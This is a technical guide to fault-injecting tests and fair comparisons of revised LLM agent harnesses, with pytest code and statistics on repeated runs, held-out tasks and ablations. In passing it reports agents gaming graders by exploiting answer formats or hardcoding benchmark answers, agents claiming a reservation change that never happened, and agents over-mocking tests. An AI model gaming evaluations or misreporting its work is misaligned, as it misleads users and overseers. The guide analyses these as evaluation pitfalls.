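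A fair comparison of two recovery methods gives both the same faults and the same number of attempts. In Babu and Agrawal (2026), *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, a system that chose its response by the type of failure solved 94.0% of simulated tasks with one recovery attempt, while plain retrying solved 85.3%. The gap was smaller with more attempts, so giving the methods unequal numbers of attempts could easily hide or exaggerate the benefit of better error handling.

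Counting how often each fallback runs in real use catches problems that tests can't. If a fallback runs on a third of all calls, the main source is broken and has not been fixed. A fallback that never runs may not be worth maintaining. A separate counter is better than a line in the log, which is easy to miss. The failures that Yuan and colleagues reproduced printed a median of 824 log messages each.

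### Which faults to inject

Five faults cover most of what a tool-using script will meet.

| Fault | What to inject | Usual duration | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | No reply within the time limit | Temporary | Retry, if repeating the call is safe |
| Rate limit | Status 429, "too many requests" | Temporary | Wait, then retry |
| Changed schema | A renamed field or parameter | Lasting | Correct the call, or report the error |
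| Truncated data | A "successful" reply with rows missing | Either | Fetch the rest, or report the gap |
| Denied access | Status 403 | Lasting | Stop and report it |

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies errors by whether the right next step is to repeat the call, change it, or stop. A call that timed out may still have gone through, so a test of a tool that sends refunds or updates tickets must check the service's own records, as Xu did, and not only the tool's log.

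Most of these faults are worth testing in both a temporary and a lasting version. A timeout that clears after one call tests the retry, while one that never clears tests what the code does when retrying fails. AgentCheck changes only one response, so any repeated call gets the normal reply. Retrying even improved the weakest agent's results on denied permissions, though in practice these rarely disappear a second later.

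Injected errors should also look like real ones. Kaynar and colleagues used the messages that the real components produce, such as SQLite's "database is locked". For live agents, the position of the message also matters, because Woo and colleagues found that identical feedback led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, where agents normally see it, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A test that put the error in a new user message could make an agent look better at recovering than it is.

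### A fault test for the exchange-rate tool

The last version of `get_rate` requests a rate from a central bank and uses a market feed if the request times out or the bank can't be reached. A test can replace the function that sends web requests with one that produces scripted results.

```python
def reply(body, status=200):
    r = requests.Response()
    r.status_code = status
    r._content = json.dumps(body).encode()
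    return r

def inject(monkeypatch, plan):
    calls = []
    def fake_get(url, **kwargs):
        calls.append(url)
        steps = plan[url]
        step = steps.pop(0) if len(steps) > 1 else steps[0]
        if isinstance(step, Exception):
            raise step
        return step
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "get", fake_get)
    monkeypatch.setattr(time, "sleep", lambda seconds: None)
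    return calls
```

The plan lists what each source does on successive calls, and the last entry repeats. A list with only a timeout is thus a lasting outage, while a timeout followed by a good reply is a temporary one. (`monkeypatch` is a feature of the testing tool pytest that undoes the replacement after the test.)

Suppose that the true rate for Friday, 4 December 2026 is 1.10 dollars per euro. The test for a lasting outage looks like this.

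```python
def test_lasting_outage(monkeypatch):
    calls = inject(monkeypatch, {
        CENTRAL_BANK: [requests.Timeout()],
        MARKET_FEED: [reply({"rates": {"2026-12-04": 1.11}})]})
    result = get_rate("EUR", "USD", "2026-12-04", previous=1.09)
    assert calls == [CENTRAL_BANK, CENTRAL_BANK, MARKET_FEED]
    assert result["rate"] == 1.11
    assert result["degraded"]
```

The first assertion confirms that the fault occurred, that the tool retried once, and that it then used the backup. The backup's rate deliberately differs from the bank's. If both were 1.10, a test of the retry would still get the right rate after someone deleted the retry, because the backup would supply the same rate.

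Other plans cover the remaining branches. Reading through the code gives these results.

| Injected fault | Right outcome | What the tool does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank times out once | 1.10, not degraded | The same |
| Bank always times out | 1.11, degraded | The same |
| Both sources always time out | `RateUnavailable` | The same |
| Bank times out, feed gives the inverted rate | `RateUnavailable` | The same |
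| Bank denies access | An error, without calling the feed | The same |
| Bank renames its "rates" field | An error, without calling the feed | The same |
| Bank returns status 429 once | A short wait, then 1.10 | Raises an error without retrying |
| Bank's reply omits Friday's rate | An error or a warning | Returns Thursday's rate, not degraded |

The tool gets the last two cases wrong. It gives up on a rate limit that would have cleared, but the user at least sees an error. When Friday's rate is missing, the tool widens its search as it would on a public holiday and returns Thursday's rate with Thursday's date. A caller that checks only `degraded` will accept the old rate. Fixing this requires a calendar of the days on which the bank publishes rates.

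A test that looked only for crashes would flag the rate limit and pass the missing Friday, although the missing Friday does more harm.

If a later revision deleted `timeout=5` from the real request, the fake request function would still raise a timeout and the tests would still pass, but the real tool could hang forever. The test should therefore also check that the code sets a time limit, or run once against a local server that never replies.

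Agents use such stand-ins, called mocks, more than people do. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of the test changes that agents committed added mocks, compared with 26% for other developers. A passing test that uses a mock is good evidence only if the mock behaves like the real service.

### Benchmarks that inject faults

The exchange-rate tests are deterministic, so one run of each is enough. An agent with a model in the loop may respond differently each time, and its behaviour also depends on how the user words the request. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, varies repetition, wording and faults together:

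$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{average over tasks of pass}^k \text{ at rewording level } \varepsilon \text{ and fault level } \lambda.$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs that must all succeed. At higher $\varepsilon$, the request contains synonyms, different date formats, irrelevant details or corrections. A higher $\lambda$ means more frequent faults. A program checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the agent can reach that state by any sequence of actions.

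Gupta tested two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks. Gemini's success rate was 96.9% with the original wording and 88.1% with heavier rewording. Gupta gives 84.0% for rewording and faults combined, but no whole number of successes in the 80 runs the design implies gives that rate. The 96.9% matches 155 successes in 160 runs, which would include runs with and without faults. So the results show the effect of rewording fairly clearly, but not the separate effect of faults.

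In another experiment, runs with rate limits had the lowest success rate, 93.75%, and runs with timeouts had the highest, 98.75%. With 80 runs for each fault, the difference between five failures and one could easily be chance. The published fault procedure also draws a new random result for every call, so even the fault that represents a suspended account can vanish on the next call. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about lasting outages.

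Random faults make a failure hard to reproduce. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) solves this by storing a fault plan with each of its 6,800 tasks. The plan specifies what triggers the fault, such as the third call to a certain tool or an argument that matches a pattern. Any random choices come from a fixed seed, so a developer can replay the same faults after changing the code.

The published results come from three sets of fixed rules, without a language model, and each set solved 25% of the 1,000 test tasks. Rules that repaired faulty arguments raised the recovery rate on timeouts from zero to 50.2%. But the success rate on tasks with timeouts rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%, so the repairs seem to have helped mainly on tasks that the simplest rules could already finish. A revision can likewise raise an agent's recovery rate without helping it solve more tasks.

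All three sets of rules had a success rate of zero on tasks with rate limits or denied access. No set of rules could do better if nothing can clear the fault.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by ensuring that at least two separate combinations of functions can answer each question. The benchmark has 830 database questions and 4,450 functions. When the agent tries one combination, the environment disables a function in it and tells the agent to try another.

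| Model (all from 2024) | Correct, no fault | Correct, function disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

These models are old, so the size of the drop probably doesn't apply to current ones, but its cause is still informative. In more than half of the failures, the agent never found the right function among the thousands available. When Qwen had only the necessary functions in its prompt, it lost little accuracy when one of them failed. If the code names the fallback, as `get_rate` does, the agent doesn't have to search for one.

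Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 was fairly willing to give up, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. A good set of fault tests checks that the code finds the answer when another route exists and reports failure when none does.

### When a fault test misleads

The most basic problem in testing an error path is that the intended fault may never occur. Kraishan attached some faults to particular tools, so they took effect only if the agent called those tools. The missing-tool fault occurred in only 71% of its trials and the renamed-parameter fault in 74%, even though the reference solutions used the affected tools. Kraishan excluded the other trials because counting them would have credited agents with surviving faults they never encountered.

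Before collecting data, Kraishan also tested the injector, confirming that each fault occurred exactly once and that fault-free runs had none. Xu's first trials with lost or delayed replies left no direct record of which had happened, so Xu repeated the experiment with an injector that wrote a receipt. In the exchange-rate test, the `calls` list serves as the receipt.

A fault can also occur without changing the outcome. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the agent reached the fault-free run's state in 59.6% of trials. Nearly all of the 40% mismatch after a timeout was therefore ordinary variation between runs, which a test that expected perfect agreement would wrongly attribute to the timeout. Only the missing-tool fault clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%.

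Corrupted values barely changed the final-state result either (60.4%), but this is less reassuring because an agent can read a wrong account balance and report it to the user while the database stays correct. The test therefore has to check both the database and the agent's answer.

It is also easy to misread why an agent accepted a false result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into simulated airline and retail tasks only after the agent had solved the same task without a fault. In one experiment, the tool returned "success" when the agent asked it to change a reservation, but the reservation stayed the same. The agent could discover this only by reading the reservation again.

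In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on to treat the change as done. He et al. checked when the agent in each of those runs saw evidence that the change wasn't done.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Before first relying on the change | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only the 17 agents in the first row relied on the change despite having seen evidence against it. The other 84 had not checked the reservation before relying on the change. Telling them to take contradictory evidence seriously would not help, but code that reads the reservation after every change would give them that evidence.

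Models differed greatly in whether they looked at the reservation before relying on the reported change. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, the number of agents that accepted the false success rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 stopped claiming that the change had gone through. A test that checks only the final message would count those runs as recoveries, even if the agent had already told the customer that the flight was changed. He and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected its claim, and whether anyone repaired the consequences. The last requires checking the reservation itself.

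## How to compare the old version with the new one

Fault tests show whether the new branches work when something breaks, but not whether the new version gives right answers more often in ordinary use. Finding that out requires running both versions on tasks and comparing the results. A fair comparison has four requirements.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated runs | A lucky run looks like an improvement |
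| Held-out tasks | The new version contains fixes for the very tasks that score it |
| A matched budget | The new version wins because it had more attempts or more feedback |
| Removal of one addition at a time | Useless or harmful additions stay in because another one works |

If the revised code can reach the answers or the grader, its scores mean nothing, however careful the comparison.

### Repeated runs

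Suppose a tool solves a task with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

At $p = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, pass@k is 99.8% and pass^k is 41%. Pass@k is relevant only if a person or a test can pick out the right answer.

pass@k can even favour the worse tool. A tool that solves every task half the time has a pass@4 of 94%. A tool that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@4 of 90%. Their pass^4 scores are 6% and 90%.

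In practice $p$ is unknown, so you have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. For a task that succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k},$$

and then average over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, which is too high on average, because overestimating $p$ raises $p^4$ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

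The averaging has to come last because tasks differ so much. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

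The total score also changes from run to run. Across ten runs of the same agent, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. The variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choices least random. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. It went on to search different places in the two runs and fixed the bug in only one.

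Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical amount of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These and later sample sizes assume a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Three runs are often too few. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agents and models by their three-run averages, and the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

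The evaluation that got a version accepted shouldn't count towards its final score, since luck may have helped it win. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated every intermediate version from sixteen revision runs on Terminal-Bench, using the same validation tasks eight times each. The gains recorded during revision had reached 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-evaluated gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

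Comparing two methods of revising code takes more work than comparing two versions of the code. Each run of a method produces a different final version, so the whole revision loop has to be run several times. In 171 results that Zeng and colleagues collected from nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 independent runs of each method. With one run each, the best of four methods comes first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

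### Held-out tasks

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct for overfitting to the tasks used to score the new version. A good way to guard against this is to use three sets of tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent that edits the harness full traces from the development tasks but only an average score from the validation tasks. The agent never sees the test tasks, which run after it has submitted a final version. Self-Harness had only two sets, with no equivalent of the test set.

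The best validation score seen during the search overestimated the final version's score on the test tasks in 115 of 162 runs (71%). Ursekar and colleagues point out that the test tasks may have been harder than the validation tasks.

When a benchmark is small, setting tasks aside for the final score can leave too few to guide the search. For this reason, and following earlier work, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for both in *Task-CoEvolve*. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it isn't a good way to predict how well the resulting harness will do on a new task.

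Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also share its quirks. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains on twelve benchmarks and picked the rule in each revised prompt that seemed most responsible. Adding only that rule to the starting prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule usually exploited the grading, for example by matching the only answer format the grader accepted. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

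Testing on new tasks with the old grader would have shown the same large gain, so it is worth reading by hand some of the old version's answers that the grader marked wrong. If many of them are right but in the wrong format, the agent has mostly learned the format from the revision.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment. A revision loop expanded the harness of a very small model from 66 lines to 503. The new harness solved every search task without calling the model, because it contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are and fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning them. On held-out ALFWorld tasks, it did no worse than the starting harness.

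Ding and colleagues classify all of that gain as overfitting. This seems right if ALFWorld is meant to measure planning ability. But a fixed script that never calls a model would be an excellent tool for someone whose tasks all follow those templates. The held-out tasks, like the validation tasks, should therefore come from the work the tool will actually be used for.

### A matched budget

A revision loop runs the agent many times, and several attempts at a task will usually beat one even if nobody edits anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the extra attempts. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and gave four methods a budget of five attempts per task:

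- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row with the starting harness, and the agent reads a summary of the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution runs five rounds of revision on one harness that all tasks share. It uses AHE, without the part that retrieves ready-made harnesses from outside.
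- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

The starting harness had only a shell tool. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each score below is an average over the three models and two runs of each experiment.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
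| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the experiment without tests, the model had to judge its own attempts. Harness evolution ended 0.8 points below the starting harness, which is well within the noise. With GPT-5.4 mini, the starting harness scored 2.5 points higher in this experiment than in the one with tests (59.4% against 56.9%), even though a single attempt doesn't use tests. Parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points, and this result is more convincing because parallel sampling was ahead with all three models.

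When the methods had access to tests, they could learn from the results and stop at an attempt that passed. Parallel sampling scored 3.0 points higher than harness evolution overall, but the whole lead came from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution scored 2.2 points higher.

Wang and colleagues also compare single-attempt scores, which were 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for harness evolution. This comparison is less fair because parallel sampling uses the tests to pick the best of five answers, then counts that answer as a single attempt.

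The budget counts attempts at tasks but not the compute used to edit the harness. Wang and colleagues argue that this compute is small by comparison, and that counting it would only make harness evolution look worse.

More importantly, parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task, plus tests to get the full benefit, while an evolved harness can work on new tasks with one attempt each and no tests. Evolving the harness for five rounds on 89 tasks takes 445 runs, so it uses fewer runs in total after about 111 new tasks. But this saving is worthwhile only if the evolved harness does better on new tasks than the one it replaced.

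Wang and colleagues revised the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 other tasks to choose a version, and scored that version on the remaining 34.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The averages are identical, but the experiment was small. Two runs of 34 tasks on three models make 204 runs of each harness. If the runs are independent and unpaired, the 95% margin on the difference is

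$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.632 \times 0.368}{204}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 points in either direction. This is probably too wide, because both harnesses attempted the same tasks and many tasks come out the same way with either harness. If a quarter of the tasks were coin flips and the rest always had the same outcome, the margin would be about 5 points. A real gain of three or four points could still have gone unnoticed.

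Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of severe overfitting. But when they revised and scored the harness on the same tasks, the single-attempt score rose by only 2.1 points.

The harness improved so little on the tasks used to revise it that a flat result on held-out tasks is weak evidence of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that revision did little for this harness on either set. Ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 gave much the same result, with 63.0% on the held-out tasks. In the same paper, revision did help in long games.

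Ding and colleagues offer a way to split up a gain when the new version uses more computation than the old. They run the old version with as much computation as the new one uses, for example by taking a majority vote over ten attempts. They also make a copy of the new version with its benchmark-specific shortcuts switched off. The gain then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{S(\text{old, more compute}) - S(\text{old})}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\text{new}) - S(\text{new, no shortcuts})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \text{remainder}.$$

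In 21 settings with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since most of the overfitting came from ALFWorld and a maths benchmark. The rest of the gain isn't proof of a general improvement. In two of the five settings that used SWE-bench Verified, neither overfitting nor extra computation accounted for any of the gain, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks.

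### Repairing code or starting afresh

The same question about budgets applies to a single piece of code. When a program fails its tests, an agent can repair it or write a new one. A repair that succeeds on the third try is little evidence that repairing helps if three fresh attempts would have worked as well.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). On competition-style problems, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten programs and one repair of each than with 20 fresh programs. It did 3% worse with two programs and ten repairs of each than with 22 fresh programs. Repair worked better when the model had several different programs to start from.

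The models' weak point was explaining what had gone wrong. When GPT-4 worked from explanations written by human programmers instead of its own, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. Three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 378 short Python problems with up to eight retries. The conditions differed only in what the model saw on each retry.

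| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

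Repair with test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retries. Fresh attempts raised it by 18.3 points and used about half as many tokens as repair. At 7B parameters, the differences between fresh attempts and repair were too small to be significant.

When the small models saw their own failed program, they returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch. Showing them the test output made no measurable difference compared with only telling them that the program was wrong.

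These results probably don't carry over to the models most people use for agents. Showing a model its failed program did less harm as first attempts got better, and almost none at 7B. The problems were also single functions, which take little work to rewrite, whereas starting over on a tool with five working parts discards all five.

Results with stronger models are mixed. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models on short problems and used fewer tokens for all four, though the two methods ran at different temperatures. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU code, gave each method five model calls. Repair was better for four of seven models, by up to 9.9 points, and fresh attempts were better for two, including GPT-5.4 (by 5.6 points). *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive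 Systems* (2026) reports that feedback from a verifier beat independent restarts by about 14 points on one kind of problem and by much less on another.

The Terminal-Bench experiments suggest that whether repair (here, sequential refinement) beats fresh attempts (parallel sampling) depends heavily on the quality of the feedback. Fresh attempts led by 3.0 points without tests, but repair led by 5.1 points with them and was ahead for all three models. A capable model with reliable tests will probably do better by repairing its code, but a comparison should still include fresh attempts because they are easy to run and sometimes win.

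### Removing one addition at a time

A new version may contain a retry, a fallback and six other changes, so a better total score doesn't show which of them helped. The usual method is to remove one change, run the code with the rest, and see how much the score falls.

The exchange-rate tool shows why the results should be interpreted carefully. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 calls failed, a retry recovered 25 of them, and the unchecked backup was right 60% of the time.

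| Version | Correct | Silent failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither addition | 900 | 0 |
| Retry only | 925 | 0 |
| Backup only | 960 | 40 |
| Both | 970 | 30 |

Removing the retry from the full version loses only 10 correct rates, while adding the retry alone gains 25, because the backup recovers some of the same calls. If two additions recovered exactly the same calls, removing either one would change nothing, and someone might delete both, thinking neither was needed.

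Additions can also depend on each other, so a useful one can look useless when tested alone. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examined a revised harness for a 9B model that included a ledger and a file of lessons. The ledger alone gave no improvement over the bare model beyond noise. With both, the score was 0.076 higher on development tasks and 0.092 higher on held-out tasks.

Removing several other parts of that harness, including a checkpoint and a set of hard blocks, made no difference beyond noise. A harness for a smaller 4B model had an exit gate, a check before the agent finishes. Removing the gate did not lower the score on the development tasks but lowered the held-out score by 0.077. The removal tests should therefore also use held-out tasks.

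For an error handler, the removal test needs injected faults, because ordinary tasks will seldom reach it.

*ModularRSI* (2026) removed parts of its revision method one at a time and ran the resulting harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reporting pass^k for each removal also helps.

| Method | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 47.6% | 58.4% | 30.3% |
| Full method | 52.4% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
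| Without validation gates | 48.3% | 61.8% | 30.3% |
| Without the function library | 49.8% | 62.9% | 31.5% |
| Without trajectory comparison | 50.6% | 64.0% | 34.8% |

Without the validation gates, which reject edits that fail a test, the revised harness solved three more tasks than the unrevised one in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), but no more tasks in all three attempts (pass^3). The paper says that each of the three removals clearly degraded performance, but removing trajectory comparison changed each measure by one task, which is far too little to tell whether it did.

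Testing many additions also produces false positives. If ten useless additions each have a 5% chance of looking useful, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this correction.

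### How many tasks and runs to use

Both versions should attempt the same tasks, so that you can compare them task by task. Suppose they each attempt 100 tasks once.

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version solves it | 55 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 25 |

The old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 70. The win-and-loss formula from the acceptance rules uses only the 20 tasks on which the versions differ. The new version wins 15 of these and loses 5, which gives $p = 0.02$. Pairing the results by task also gives a 95% margin of about 9 points on the 10-point difference. If you treat the two percentages as unrelated, the margin is about 13 points, so there may be no improvement.

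A few lines of code do the calculation:

```python
def compare(old, new):      # success rate per task, in the same order
    diffs = [n - o for o, n in zip(old, new)]
    mean = statistics.mean(diffs)
    margin = 1.96 * statistics.stdev(diffs) / len(diffs) ** 0.5
    return mean, mean - margin, mean + margin
```

If each task runs several times, the margin of error should be calculated from each task's average result. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that counting ten runs of one task as ten independent tasks makes the margin too small. Counting close variants of a task as independent, such as a chart of Bitcoin prices and one of Ethereum prices, has the same effect. On one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

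Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired comparison can reliably detect. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each version per task, it is

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2)/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. You can estimate both from a small pilot with a few runs per task. If each $\sigma^2$ is 0.10 and $\omega^2$ is 0.05, the formula gives these values.

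| Runs per task | 89 tasks | 300 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.8 points | 8.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 8.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 7.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |

More runs help a lot at first and then very little, because they don't reduce $\omega^2$. With 89 tasks, even unlimited runs could not reliably detect a difference below 6.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' figure of nine runs for a 2-point improvement is consistent with this limit, because it applies to whether one version is better on those particular 500 tasks, while Miller's formula applies to all tasks of the same kind.

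Many tasks contribute little to a comparison. When Miyai and colleagues ran two starting harnesses on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Luna, both solved 34 of the 89 tasks and neither solved 32, so only 23 tasks showed a difference. Their search method runs tasks that separate harnesses more often, and it finished about one point below a full search with a fifth of the runs. Using fewer runs this way is sensible during revision, but the final comparison needs to include the tasks that the old version always solves, because those are the ones a revision can break.

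Their full search with GPT-5.6 Luna took 890 runs and cost $117, or about 13 cents per run. At that price, running two versions five times each on 300 tasks would cost about $400, and the comparison would still miss most improvements smaller than five points.

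## Where revised tools have helped on new tasks

Wang and colleagues found that an evolved harness did no better than its starting version on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, but five other studies from 2026 report gains on tasks not used in the revision. Some of these gains are large, but the largest come from revising code that initially lacked a basic feature, such as a web search tool or a limit on how much text a command can return.

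### Supplying what the starting harness lacked

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu (2026) started from a 49-line harness with a short prompt, a shell tool and a simple loop. It had no limit on how long a command could run or how much of its output went into the next prompt. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks covering command-line work, a simulated phone, Treasury documents, bank customer service and software issues.

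The same model, running in the same harness, then read the full records and the graders' output and edited the code. The system accepted any edit that stayed within a limit on new lines and completed a trial run with a mock model. It never compared the scores of the old and new versions.

Xu tested the results on separate tasks from the five benchmarks, alongside engineer-built harnesses: Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

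| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change (95% interval) | Engineers' harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

Few studies repeat the whole revision loop, but the figure for Sol averages three independent runs of it. Their final scores were within a point of each other, which is good evidence that Sol's gain was not due to a lucky run.

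Xu also tested one of Sol's harnesses on five benchmarks that the loop had never used. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, almost level with Codex at 71.2. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers questions by searching about 100,000 stored web pages. Its success rate on that benchmark rose from 34% to 90%. Scores on the other four rose by an average of 1.6 points, which could be chance.

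With the starting harness, a broad search could return millions of characters, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run on 65 of the 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. The evolved harness shortens long output, and with it the agent answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly. The improvement did transfer to new tasks, but Codex and Claude Code already shorten long output, so a team starting from either is unlikely to see a similar gain.

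*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models improve harnesses, shows a similar pattern. Nine models each revised a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the scores and records from 160 tasks. The final versions then ran on 448 other tasks.

| Kind of task | Starting harness | Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised by Claude Opus 4.8 | Built by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
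| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |

Sol had the largest overall gain, 16.6 points. The overall score gives equal weight to two search benchmarks, two office benchmarks and one general benchmark. Search accounted for 13.1 of the 16.6 points and office work for only 1.3. The starting harness had a shell but no dedicated search tool, and Sol wrote tools for searching the web and reading pages.

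Gains elsewhere will probably be smaller than 16.6 points. Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose scores had varied with the quality of the harness in earlier trials. That choice makes sense for a test of revising skill, but it favours large gains. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Tools for work that repeats

Other gains come from sparing an agent repeated work. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TEAL, a system for answering questions about data lakes, which are large collections of tables, documents and other files in mixed formats. TEAL builds a library of tools from about 50 practice questions, then freezes the library and tests it on other questions about the same files.

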